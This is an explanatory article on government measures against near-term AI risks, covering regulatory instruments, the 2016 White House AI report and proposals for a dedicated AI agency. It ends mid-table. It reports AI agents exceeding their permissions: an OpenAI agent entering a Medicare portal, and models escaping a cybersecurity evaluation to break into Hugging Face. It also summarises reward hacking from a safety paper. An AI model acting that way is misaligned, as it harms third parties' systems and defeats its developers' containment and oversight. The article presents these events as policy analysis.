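# What public bodies do about near-term AI risks: government reports, proposed measures and what came of them

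## What public bodies can do about AI risks

Governments deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) through ministries, agencies, regulators, standards institutes and parliaments. These public bodies act with public authority or spend public money. Since about 2016, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have published reports on AI safety and proposed or tried measures ranging from written advice for carmakers to fines for developers of large AI models. Most of this work concerns near-term risk, which is harm from AI systems that already exist or that people expect within a few years. Long-term risk usually means harm from far more capable systems whose design nobody yet knows.

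### Near-term risk and its moving edge

In April and May 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported the incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May alone, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

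A medical AI program can miss a disease. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, reviewed 24,427 screening mammograms from Johns Hopkins, where radiologists work with a program that rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Of the 205 patients who had breast cancer, the program rated 17 as low risk. The radiologists, who were free to disregard the rating, caught nine of those 17.

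A software agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can enter a system without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

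In 2016 most people would have called that last example speculation about the distant future. What counts as a near-term risk depends on what exists and what people expect soon, so it changes whenever systems improve. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes emergency planning for a loss of control over AI systems in its list of near-term measures, though loss of control has long been a standard example of a long-term risk. OpenAI's framework for severe risks covers AI that improves itself, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

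As AI systems improve, they also bring new, more ordinary risks. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered only systems that could drive on freeways without a driver, since cars without that ability could not make the mistake. A public body that puts a fixed list of near-term risks in its rules should therefore expect to update it.

### Eight tasks

The things a public body can do about such risks fall roughly into eight tasks:

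- Gathering information. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had failed to stop for school buses, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.
- Funding research. The National Science Foundation, a large funder of American university science, pays for basic research into safe and reliable AI.
- Writing standards. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, works with companies and outside experts on good practice for managing the risks of new models.
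- Testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, evaluates models made by the AI company Anthropic for nuclear and radiological risks, as CSET reports.
- Approving products. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and on 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported.
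- Requiring reports. US regulations oblige vehicle manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety defects; in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) Waymo disclosed that its cars might slow down for a flooded road without stopping.
- Ordering recalls or fines. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to recall a defective product, and Waymo's recall over construction zones took in 3,871 driving systems.
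- Setting rules for its own purchases and use. In April 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards wherever they use AI for decisions with serious consequences.

A public body can fund research and publish standards without compelling anyone, but it needs legal power to require reports or product approval, order recalls or impose fines. It can test a company's models without such power if the company cooperates, as Anthropic does with the nuclear agency, but it can't insist if the company refuses.

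In practice these tasks overlap. NHTSA's school-bus inquiry began on 17 October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified the regulator of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was new software, so no owner had to bring a car to a garage. Waymo's own safety board decided on the construction-zone recall, without an order from NHTSA. The effect of a regulator's power is hard to measure because companies often act before the regulator uses it, and a count of formal orders leaves out what companies did to avoid one.

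### Guidance, agreements, orders and statutes

A public body can pursue the same aim through instruments of very different strength, and the choice largely decides how long a measure lasts.

Guidance is published advice that a company can ignore without direct penalty. The body that wrote it can withdraw or replace it without going to the legislature. CSET points out that agreed best practices may help courts decide what counts as "reasonable care" when someone sues over an injury, so guidance can still gain some legal force indirectly.

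At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers signed a voluntary agreement called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders, including governments. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time.) Voluntary agreements apply only to the companies that sign them, and only for as long as those companies choose to comply. If a signatory abandons its commitments, a government can seldom do much more than complain publicly.

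An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds those agencies, but it applies to private companies only where existing law gives the president power over them. A later president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden signed a long order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his new term. Some of what an order starts can outlast it. CAISI, for example, began as the AI Safety Institute while Biden's order was in force, and continued after the revocation with a new name and a changed mission.

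A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone within its scope, courts enforce it, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. In the United States, a federal statute can also override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Agencies fill in the detail with regulations, which are also binding and which they can usually change only after public consultation. The regulation that required Waymo to report its construction-zone failures was issued under a vehicle safety statute that Congress passed in 1966, long before driverless taxis existed.

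However, the procedure that makes it hard for a new government to undo a good statute also makes a bad statute hard to correct. A statute can also remain in force but have very little effect if the body responsible for it lacks the means to act.

### What regulatory capacity consists of

Regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, information, money and legal power that a public body needs for its task. A body that is strong in one of these can still be unable to do its task because it lacks another.

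OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the break-in at 2.42 am on 10 September 2026, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the message almost 36 hours later, in what Information Age describes as a daily sweep of the inbox. It confirmed the weakness in the portal on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard on the ninth. The agency had a security centre with analysts on duty around the clock, but the warning didn't arrive there. Staff numbers were therefore probably less of a problem than the lack of a route from the inbox to the people who could act.

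Information is often what public bodies lack most. Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls and knows which software each one runs, while NHTSA's report on the construction zones consists of what Waymo submitted. The imbalance is larger for frontier models. According to CSET, the US government understood earlier technologies because it had funded them and helped to develop them, whereas private companies hold the important facts about frontier models. Sometimes even the company does not have those facts yet. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, and the company's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after searching retrospectively through billions of runs. A duty to report incidents within three days of discovery would not have required OpenAI to report anything in the weeks before it discovered this one.

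Governments have some expertise that AI companies lack. Few AI developers know much about building nuclear weapons, and fewer are allowed to see the classified data that a government laboratory can use to check a model's answers. But government agencies also have gaps in their knowledge. CSET wants the Department of Homeland Security to prepare for AI emergencies, and says the department and the agencies it would coordinate must first learn more about AI. Public bodies need money mainly to hire experts, whom AI companies pay far more than a civil service does. CSET judges that CAISI has had some success on a low budget, which is also an argument for giving it a larger one.

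A public body's legal power is limited by subject and territory. The California DMV could restrict Waymo because Waymo needs its permit, but the restriction applies only within the state. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company took its cars off freeways in all its markets, though the California decision did not require it to do so in Phoenix.

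### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a well-equipped regulator has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why this is hard. While a technology is young and easy to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that many who cite it have read little else of the book.

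The second half of the dilemma results from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Once a technology is widely used, other technologies depend on it, and each dependency makes the first one harder to change. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares the result to a train that can only follow its track.

Johns Hopkins introduced its mammography software in March 2024. To learn which cancers the software had missed, Ambinder and colleagues had to wait at least a year after each examination to see who fell ill, and they published in October 2026. They also found that the software gave cancer-free patients an elevated rating about 6 per cent of the time if they had had breast surgery or carried a clip from an earlier biopsy, compared with 2.7 per cent for other cancer-free patients. Earlier validation studies of such software had largely left out patients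 with that history. More diligence in 2024 would not have produced the follow-up data sooner, but a regulator could have asked for a test on that group before approval.

A program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how an AI system can become entrenched. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When outsiders tested it at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays. *From Algorithm to Bedside* uses these figures to show how a model can fail in practice. Epic released a revised version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems,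 and the new one did better in all four. Even the new version, when set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, was right about only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged, depending on the hospital. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the old version.

Software is easier to change than the power stations and motorways of Collingridge's day, at least where one company runs every copy. Waymo began sending out its construction-zone fix on 16 June 2026 and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. But a quick change may not fix the problem. By November three Waymo cars had again driven into a construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the DMV concluded that the earlier corrections had not worked. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Where a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up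 the trained system, for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies.

To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge's book recommends keeping several technical options open, watching constantly for errors, and preferring decisions that people can later correct at low cost, as Genus and Stirling recount. A permit with conditions fits that advice rather well, since the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways and still allow it on city streets. Liebert and Schmidt are more sceptical. They observe that Collingridge never defined "early" and "late", and that someone who applied his criteria strictly might end up developing no new technology.

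### Two disputes

Governments that agree on all of this still disagree about who should do the work. Some would leave AI to sector regulators, the agencies already responsible for one kind of product or activity. A road safety agency knows about lane closures and a medical regulator knows about follow-up after a mammogram. Software errors in the two areas have little else in common, and both agencies already hold legal powers that a new body would wait years to receive. Others, including several academics who proposed a dedicated AI agency around 2016, reply that general-purpose systems are used across sectors. OpenAI's agent was doing health research when it broke into a government computer, and which sector regulator should have been watching it is not obvious. A single agency could also gather scarce experts instead of leaving each regulator to compete for them. The choice depends largely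 on whether preventing harm mainly requires knowledge of AI or knowledge of fields such as roads and hospitals, and the answer may differ between a driving system and a frontier model. There are also intermediate designs, such as a central testing centre that advises sector regulators but has no powers of its own.

The other dispute is over whether rules should be voluntary or binding. Voluntary measures start quickly and let a government find out what is feasible before it legislates. CSET makes this argument on the ground that comprehensive legislation may be years away. Work on best practices might show, for example, that a limit on intolerable risk is workable, or that a demanded level of resistance to misuse is not. Advocates of binding rules answer that companies are least likely to keep a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. CSET concedes much of this. It expects competition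 to push companies towards releasing models that cross their own risk limits, because a rival may release something similar anyway, and it would turn to legislation if companies do not voluntarily disclose enough. Opponents of early legislation cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, arguing that lawmakers would be fixing requirements before anyone knows which ones reduce harm. Their critics cite the second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched.

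## The 2016 White House report and the rival idea of an AI agency

In October 2016, three months before President Obama left office, the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI with 23 recommendations. The report advised leaving regulation of AI to the agencies that already oversaw cars, aircraft and other products, and improving those agencies' understanding of it. Between 2014 and 2017, three American legal writers argued instead for a new public body. Ryan Calo wanted a small commission of advisers, Matthew Scherer an agency that certifies AI systems, and Andrew Tutt a regulator that could keep dangerous software off the market. Congress has not created any of these bodies.

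The council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Its subcommittee on machine learning, which began in May 2016 with members from 20 departments and agencies, wrote the report after public consultation. Between 24 May and 7 July, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and partners including universities held five public workshops, in Seattle, Washington, DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, which drew more than 2,000 people. OSTP also received 161 responses to a public request for information that closed on 22 July. A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, covered federally funded research.

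The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, published a sample of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The responses differed widely on long-term risk. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding what AI is. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language while nobody could quantify the danger. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research on topics including how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption. A respondent from Boeing worried that rich and powerful people would have their brains emulated in software.

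The National Science and Technology Council found a general consensus among respondents to the public request that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. This was a consensus only of interested parties who chose to respond, but it matched the council's recommendation.

### Existing law first

Under the council's rule for regulating AI products, a regulator first weighs the risks that AI may reduce in a product against those it may add. If an added risk falls within an existing body of regulation, the regulator checks whether the current rules already deal with it, and adapts them if they don't. If the adapted rules would raise costs or delay useful products, the regulator looks for a version that reduces the cost or delay but protects safety and fair competition equally well. The council illustrated this with the Transportation Department's handling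 of driverless cars and drones.

A regulator that follows this rule can use its existing powers immediately. NHTSA, for example, could already recall vehicles that posed an unreasonable risk, whether the fault was in a floor mat or a neural network. The rule also avoids having to define AI in law, which Scherer, who advocated a new agency, thought would be hard.

But the rule applies only to risks that fall within an existing regime, and the council gave no procedure for risks that fall outside every regime. That omission seemed less important in 2016 than it does now, because most AI systems then clearly belonged to some sector. They were what the council called Narrow AI, a collection of separate methods for separate problems. The council did discuss one exception, the software that some American judges consulted when they set bail or sentences. No product regulator had approved it, and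 ProPublica journalists had published evidence that one such tool produced racially biased scores. The council addressed such cases through recommendations on the government's own conduct.

### Experts, milestones and research money

Existing agencies need people who understand AI if they are to regulate it. Under Recommendation 5, agencies should involve senior technical experts in regulatory decisions, alongside staff who know the existing rules. Under Recommendation 6, they should use every available method of hiring and exchanging staff, including a federal programme that lends employees to universities and state governments, and borrows theirs, for limited periods. Neither recommendation sets a number of posts, a budget or a deadline. Agencies also started with very different levels of research and development funding. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year,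 while the Department of Labor had $14 million.

The National Science and Technology Council also wanted the government to watch for signs of much more capable AI. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers which milestones would show that human-level AI was approaching. Some would look for success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others would look for a single method that did the work of several older ones. The rest named specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to a new one. With transfer learning, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster.

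Recommendation 10 makes the subcommittee responsible for monitoring such milestones and reporting on them to senior officials, and recommendation 11 extends this monitoring to other countries. Under recommendation 12, industry should keep the government informed, including about milestones that companies expect to reach soon, but it has no duty to do so. The council itself warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. CSET's account of who holds the important facts about frontier models suggests that this is largely what happened. In an interview with *Wired* quoted by MIRI, Obama also favoured an early warning, through benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", and supposed that people would have decades to respond.

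In Recommendation 13, the council called for a steady increase in government spending on unclassified AI research, which was about $1.1 billion in 2015, with an emphasis on basic and long-term work. It relied on a standard economic argument that companies do too little basic research because the company that pays for it bears the whole cost while everyone else shares the benefit. The council cited estimates that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth. This argument supports more AI in general, and only partly safer AI. The president's chief economist, Jason Furman, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it.

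### Decisions about individuals

Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should take extra care when they use AI in consequential decisions about individuals, and check with evidence that the systems are effective and fair. The federal government can't simply order a county court to stop using a risk score, but it can attach conditions to a grant. Under Recommendation 17, agencies that pay for such systems through grants to states and cities should therefore review the terms to make sure the products are adequately transparent and supported by evidence.

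Evidence is necessary because good intentions do not prevent biased results. The council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a program learns to distinguish real names from false ones. False names tend to be fanciful, so it may learn to treat a first name that occurs only once in its data as a sign of a false name. This works well for the population as a whole, but people from a small ethnic group with its own first names will more often have a name that occurs only once, so the program will reject them more often. This happens because the group is small, even though the programmer meant no harm and the data represented the population correctly.

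An overall accuracy figure would hide this problem, as it did with a photo-captioning program that scored well in general tests but labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that developers should write a long list of possible bad outcomes and build a specialised test for each. This method depends on somebody thinking of the outcome beforehand. It also costs money, and "extra care" is too vague to make an agency spend it. Later presidents' orders to federal agencies were more specific about what to check.

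### Safety in the open world

The safety chapter begins with the principle that developers should not deploy a system unless they are justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. According to the National Science and Technology Council, this confidence is hard to reach because designers know what can happen in the closed world of a laboratory, but a system used outside it meets situations that nobody anticipated.

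To show what can go wrong, the council quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper published that summer by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers. They described five problems with the example of a cleaning robot:

- It may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that way is faster.
- It may "hack" its reward. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can switch off its camera.
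- Its owners can't check everything it does, so it must learn from occasional feedback which items to throw away and which to keep.
- It has to experiment in order to learn, but it shouldn't experiment with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The choice was a good one, because none of these problems requires a superhuman machine and all of them get worse as machines become more capable. Like the robot in the vase example, the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal pursued its task by interfering with something it should have left alone.

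The council's remedy was recommendation 19, which asks AI specialists and safety specialists to build a mature field of AI safety engineering. According to the council, engineering fields begin as a craft practised by gifted amateurs, pass through a commercial stage that relies on rules of thumb, and end with tested theory and trained professionals. Builders of bridges and aircraft have reached the last stage and know how to write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Most AI developers in 2016 did not know how to write one.

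The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, had asked for much the same in its response to OSTP, which MIRI reproduces in part. AAAI also wanted the government to fund the field and to consider whether the law should slow down any systems that act too quickly or on too large a scale for people to supervise. The council made no recommendation about such limits. It addressed recommendation 19 to the professions, so no agency had to act on it.

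### The twenty-year forecast

Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in the report's introductory letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match broad human intelligence within 20 years. The report itself puts General AI, a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, at least decades away, and describes this as the consensus of private-sector experts.

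The National Science and Technology Council's claim that human-level AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 was more confident than its own evidence allowed. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Someone who holds that view can consider it very unlikely by 2036 only if they assign almost all of that probability to the last four years. The council also noted in a footnote that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead have rarely done better than a coin toss.

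At the end of 2026, half of the 20 years have passed, and the forecast looks badly overconfident when judged by the council's own milestones, which are a fair test. A single language model now translates between all the languages in the transfer-learning example and writes the Russian poetry. One family of methods handles text, images, speech and computer code, which used to need separate techniques. The house-cleaning robot is probably the furthest behind, but software agents already carry out long and loosely specified jobs on a computer. Hardly anyone who followed these milestones would still write "very unlikely", though people dispute whether any of this amounts to General AI, and the forecast can't strictly fail before the date arrives.

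The council also concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that, whether or not the fears are justified, the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research into later ones. This is true of much of what the council proposed, since a regulator needs senior engineers either way, and the government can adopt those measures without settling the long-term dispute. It is not true of expensive measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as slowing AI development or inspecting models before a company releases them.

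Those measures are now part of ordinary policy debate. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called in 2026 for slower development of frontier AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was the first author of "Concrete Problems" and spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The calls followed several cases in which unreleased models escaped the closed environments where companies test them and attempted cyberattacks. In one, a group of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases partly support the council's position, because the break-ins were security failures, and better security is useful whatever one thinks of superintelligence. But the attackers were AI systems that their own developer had failed to contain, and in 2016 the council treated loss of control mainly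 as a matter for research.

MIRI called the result "very promising" despite the "little impact" passage, which it quoted in full. It singled out the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and noted that the council had cited a MIRI paper on the poor record of AI predictions. The Niskanen Center had just told the same officials that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs, so MIRI probably valued the respectful official discussion more than the policy conclusion.

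The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, was more reserved. Its short notice, *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contains no praise or criticism. It quotes the council's conclusion that practitioners must keep AI systems governable, open and understandable, then mentions EPIC's campaign for algorithmic transparency and its lawsuits. One lawsuit, over drones, was against the Federal Aviation Administration, which was part of the council's model example of how existing regulators should adapt.

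### Three proposals for a new body

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the first of the three proposals in 2014. His Brookings paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, opens with Toyota cars that seemed to accelerate by themselves. NHTSA found that floor mats could trap the pedal, but some experts suspected the software. The agency lacked the skill to examine it and asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo argued that NASA can't stop work on its space missions each time a regulator meets a difficult program.

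The commission would have started with a handful of engineers and experts in law and policy. It would have directed research money, advised other agencies and legislators, brought industry and academics together, and submitted briefs to courts in cases about complex software. It would have had no power to make or enforce rules, because Calo thought general enforcement "deeply inadvisable" so early. The case for a single body was that driverless cars, drones and trading algorithms raise related problems that agencies learn about separately. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 but defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to repeal the definition.

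Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) objected that Calo had left out several bodies that were already coordinating robotics policy, including OSTP. Calo's paper concedes that OSTP or the national standards institute could hold the expertise, but predicts that spreading it over several bodies would work less well as robots became more important. The other objection was that the commission would not remain an adviser. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* used the record of earlier bureaucracies to question Calo's good intentions. The suspicion has some basis, since Calo described the commission as the kernel of an agency that might later regulate the technology in earnest.

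In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016), a practising lawyer, gave the new body a larger role. The agency would certify AI systems, though companies could still sell uncertified ones. Ordinarily an injured person has to show that the manufacturer was careless. Under Scherer's scheme, the makers and operators of an uncertified system would face strict liability, which means they would pay for the harm even if they had taken every precaution. Those of a certified system would have only limited liability, so companies with risky products would have the most to gain from a certificate. The legislature would set the general aims, the agency would work out the standards, and courts would decide who was responsible in each case.

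Parts of the idea have survived. Freedman, quoted by the news site MeriTalk, proposes an optional certificate that a developer could show in court as evidence of reasonable care. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill that the Future of Life Institute offers to state legislatures, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models, as the law already does to some unusually hazardous activities.

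Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made the most far-reaching proposal. Tutt wanted an agency for software that learns, similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines Americans can buy. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016), a blog post published that March, outlined the plan before the White House held its first workshop. The long version appeared in a law review in 2017.

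*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) describes three levels of power an AI agency could have. At the lowest level, the agency would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, exempt most of them from scrutiny, and publish standards for the rest. At the next level, it could require disclosure. At the highest, companies would need its approval before selling certain algorithms, and the approval might carry conditions, such as limiting a driving system to highways.

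One of Tutt's sample standards shows how demanding approval could be. A self-driving car would have to cause, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American road deaths in 2012. If such accidents happen at random, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the standard. No company is likely to drive that far before it is allowed to sell its cars. The agency would therefore have to accept indirect evidence or approve the car in stages, and some of the testing would then take place on the public.

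### Where the experts would work

The two sides agreed that government knew too little about AI but disagreed about where to put the experts. Tutt argued that one agency could attract better staff than ten agencies or fifty states competing for the same people. The Toyota case only partly supports him. NHTSA lacked the expertise, but it borrowed some from another agency and got an answer without a new institution.

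Scherer, who supported a central agency, also made the best criticism of the expertise such an agency would have. When a technology is young, the only people who understand its risks may be those developing it, and companies will outbid a regulator for them. The field also changes direction, so the leading specialists an agency hired in one period might be poor judges of the next period's systems. This is an argument for the temporary exchanges in recommendation 6, which regularly bring in new people, although those people take their knowledge with them when they leave.

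Pooling expertise works best when many agencies face the same technical question, such as whether a general-purpose model will help someone build a weapon. The testing centre CAISI has roughly the advisory role Calo had in mind, but for frontier models instead of robots. Pooling is less useful when it takes medical knowledge to think of the question, as with the one about mammograms from patients with earlier breast surgery.

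### Gaps between regulators

Tutt's model for a central agency was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had argued that banking regulators had little interest in using their power to protect borrowers, and that the Federal Trade Commission wanted to protect them but lacked the authority. Tutt expected a similar problem with algorithms. Each safety agency would have authority over a few algorithms but lack the motivation and skill to use it consistently, and the same algorithm might face different rules in a car and a drone.

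Different rules for the same software can be justified, because a car can stop at the side of the road when its software fails but a drone over a crowd can't. Tutt's argument is stronger for systems that don't belong to any sector. There were few of those in 2017 and there are many more now, which is one reason the idea of regulating AI as such has come back. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, note that governments increasingly want to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular uses, and that legal scholars had so far offered them little help.

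The break-in at Hugging Face would have been hard for any of these designs to handle. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. No sector regulator was responsible for that evaluation, so there was nothing to adapt under the council's rule. Tutt's agency would probably have missed the evaluation because it would examine algorithms before their distribution or sale, and these models were not on sale. Calo's commission could have given advice if asked. Scherer's scheme would have worked better because strict liability applies when harm occurs, even if no product has launched, but it would have compensated Hugging Face without preventing the attack.

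### Too soon or too late

The National Science and Technology Council and most of its respondents thought it was too soon for broad regulation. Tutt replied that algorithms develop so fast that there would be hardly any time between too soon and too late to regulate them. This is Collingridge's dilemma with almost no middle period, and the progress of the following decade makes Tutt's argument more persuasive than it was in 2017.

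A new agency might also have been slow to act. Before issuing a rule, a federal agency has to analyse the costs and benefits, obtain approval from a White House office and invite public comment. Scherer warned that by the time a rule took effect, the product might already have caused the harm or gone out of use. Courts are slow too, because they can't act until somebody is hurt and sues, they decide one case at a time, and courts in different states may disagree for years. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents about a product's design, which the council's request for voluntary updates could not do.

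A new agency also needs an act of Congress, and the history of drug regulation that Tutt used to support his proposal suggests that Congress might not pass one until after a disaster. The first federal food and drug law came in 1906, after adulterated products had made people ill across the country. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid without testing it, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before selling them. It tightened the rules on clinical trials only after thalidomide, a sedative sold to pregnant women, had caused severe disabilities in thousands of babies around the world. Tutt concluded that the United States should set up an agency for algorithms before the first disaster.

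## Later orders to US agencies and how far they were carried out

The 2016 recommendations had no deadlines, and the administration that made them left office three months later. Between 2019 and 2025, Presidents Trump and Biden gave federal agencies firmer instructions in executive orders, and Congress wrote some of these into law. Agencies had to explain how they would regulate AI, publish lists of the AI they used, and test any system that could affect people's rights or safety. They missed many of the deadlines. In late 2022, three researchers could confirm that the government had carried out only about a quarter of its legal duties on AI. One agency published its first list in March 2026, four years late.

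### Plans for regulating AI

Executive Order 13859, which Trump signed in February 2019, was mainly meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. It required agencies that fund research to prioritise AI in their budgets, and the national standards institute, NIST, to plan the government's part in writing technical standards. It also required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise regulators on AI. OMB published this advice, memorandum M-21-06, in November 2020, about 16 months late. In it, OMB asked regulators not to "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and suggested alternatives to regulation, such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards.

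Each regulator then had to publish an AI plan by May 2021, listing its legal powers over AI, the information it already collected from companies, any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had complained about, and the rules it was considering. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had advised agencies to rely on existing law but gave no procedure for risks outside every agency's powers. A full set of plans would have shown where the gaps in those powers were.

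*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reports finding AI plans from only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to write one. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, more than 32 ways it was already collecting information about AI, and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA and the aviation regulator, had published no plan.

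Part of the problem was that agencies didn't know whether the order covered them. A White House committee selected the agencies, but when Lawrence and colleagues asked a committee member which ones it had chosen, they got no answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ran into the same problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that the White House science office, OSTP, tell agencies whether they were covered, but OSTP disagreed. In 2024 the departments of Agriculture, the Interior and Homeland Security were still promising to review their powers over AI by the end of the year.

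### Inventories and a voluntary framework

Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI, among them that it should be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. Its most concrete requirement was that every agency outside defence, intelligence and the independent regulators list its uses of AI each year, share the list with other agencies and publish it. If a use conflicted with the principles, the agency had to change it to comply or stop using it. The first public inventories were due in March 2022, and later that year Congress made the inventories a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act.

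Congress had already passed two other laws. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB until October 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department, to create a job category for AI specialists. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, set up a coordinating office in the White House and gave NIST two years to write a framework for managing AI risks.

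NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a few weeks late. The framework divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (deciding who in an organisation answers for the risks of its AI), "map" (working out where the organisation will use a system and whom the system could harm), "measure" (testing for those harms) and "manage" (deciding which harms to deal with first and how). NIST set no maximum level of risk, so an organisation can carry out all four functions and still decide that a high error rate is acceptable. The framework is also voluntary for both agencies and companies.

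### Counting what agencies had done

For their wider study, Lawrence and colleagues read the two Trump orders and the AI in Government Act line by line and listed all 45 instructions to federal bodies. They noted whether each instruction set a fixed deadline, required a specific action with no deadline, or described a continuing task. In October and November 2022 they searched public documents for evidence that someone had carried out each instruction. Where an instruction was vague, they interpreted it in the agency's favor.

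| Source of the duty | Duties | Carried out | Not carried out on time | Impossible to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
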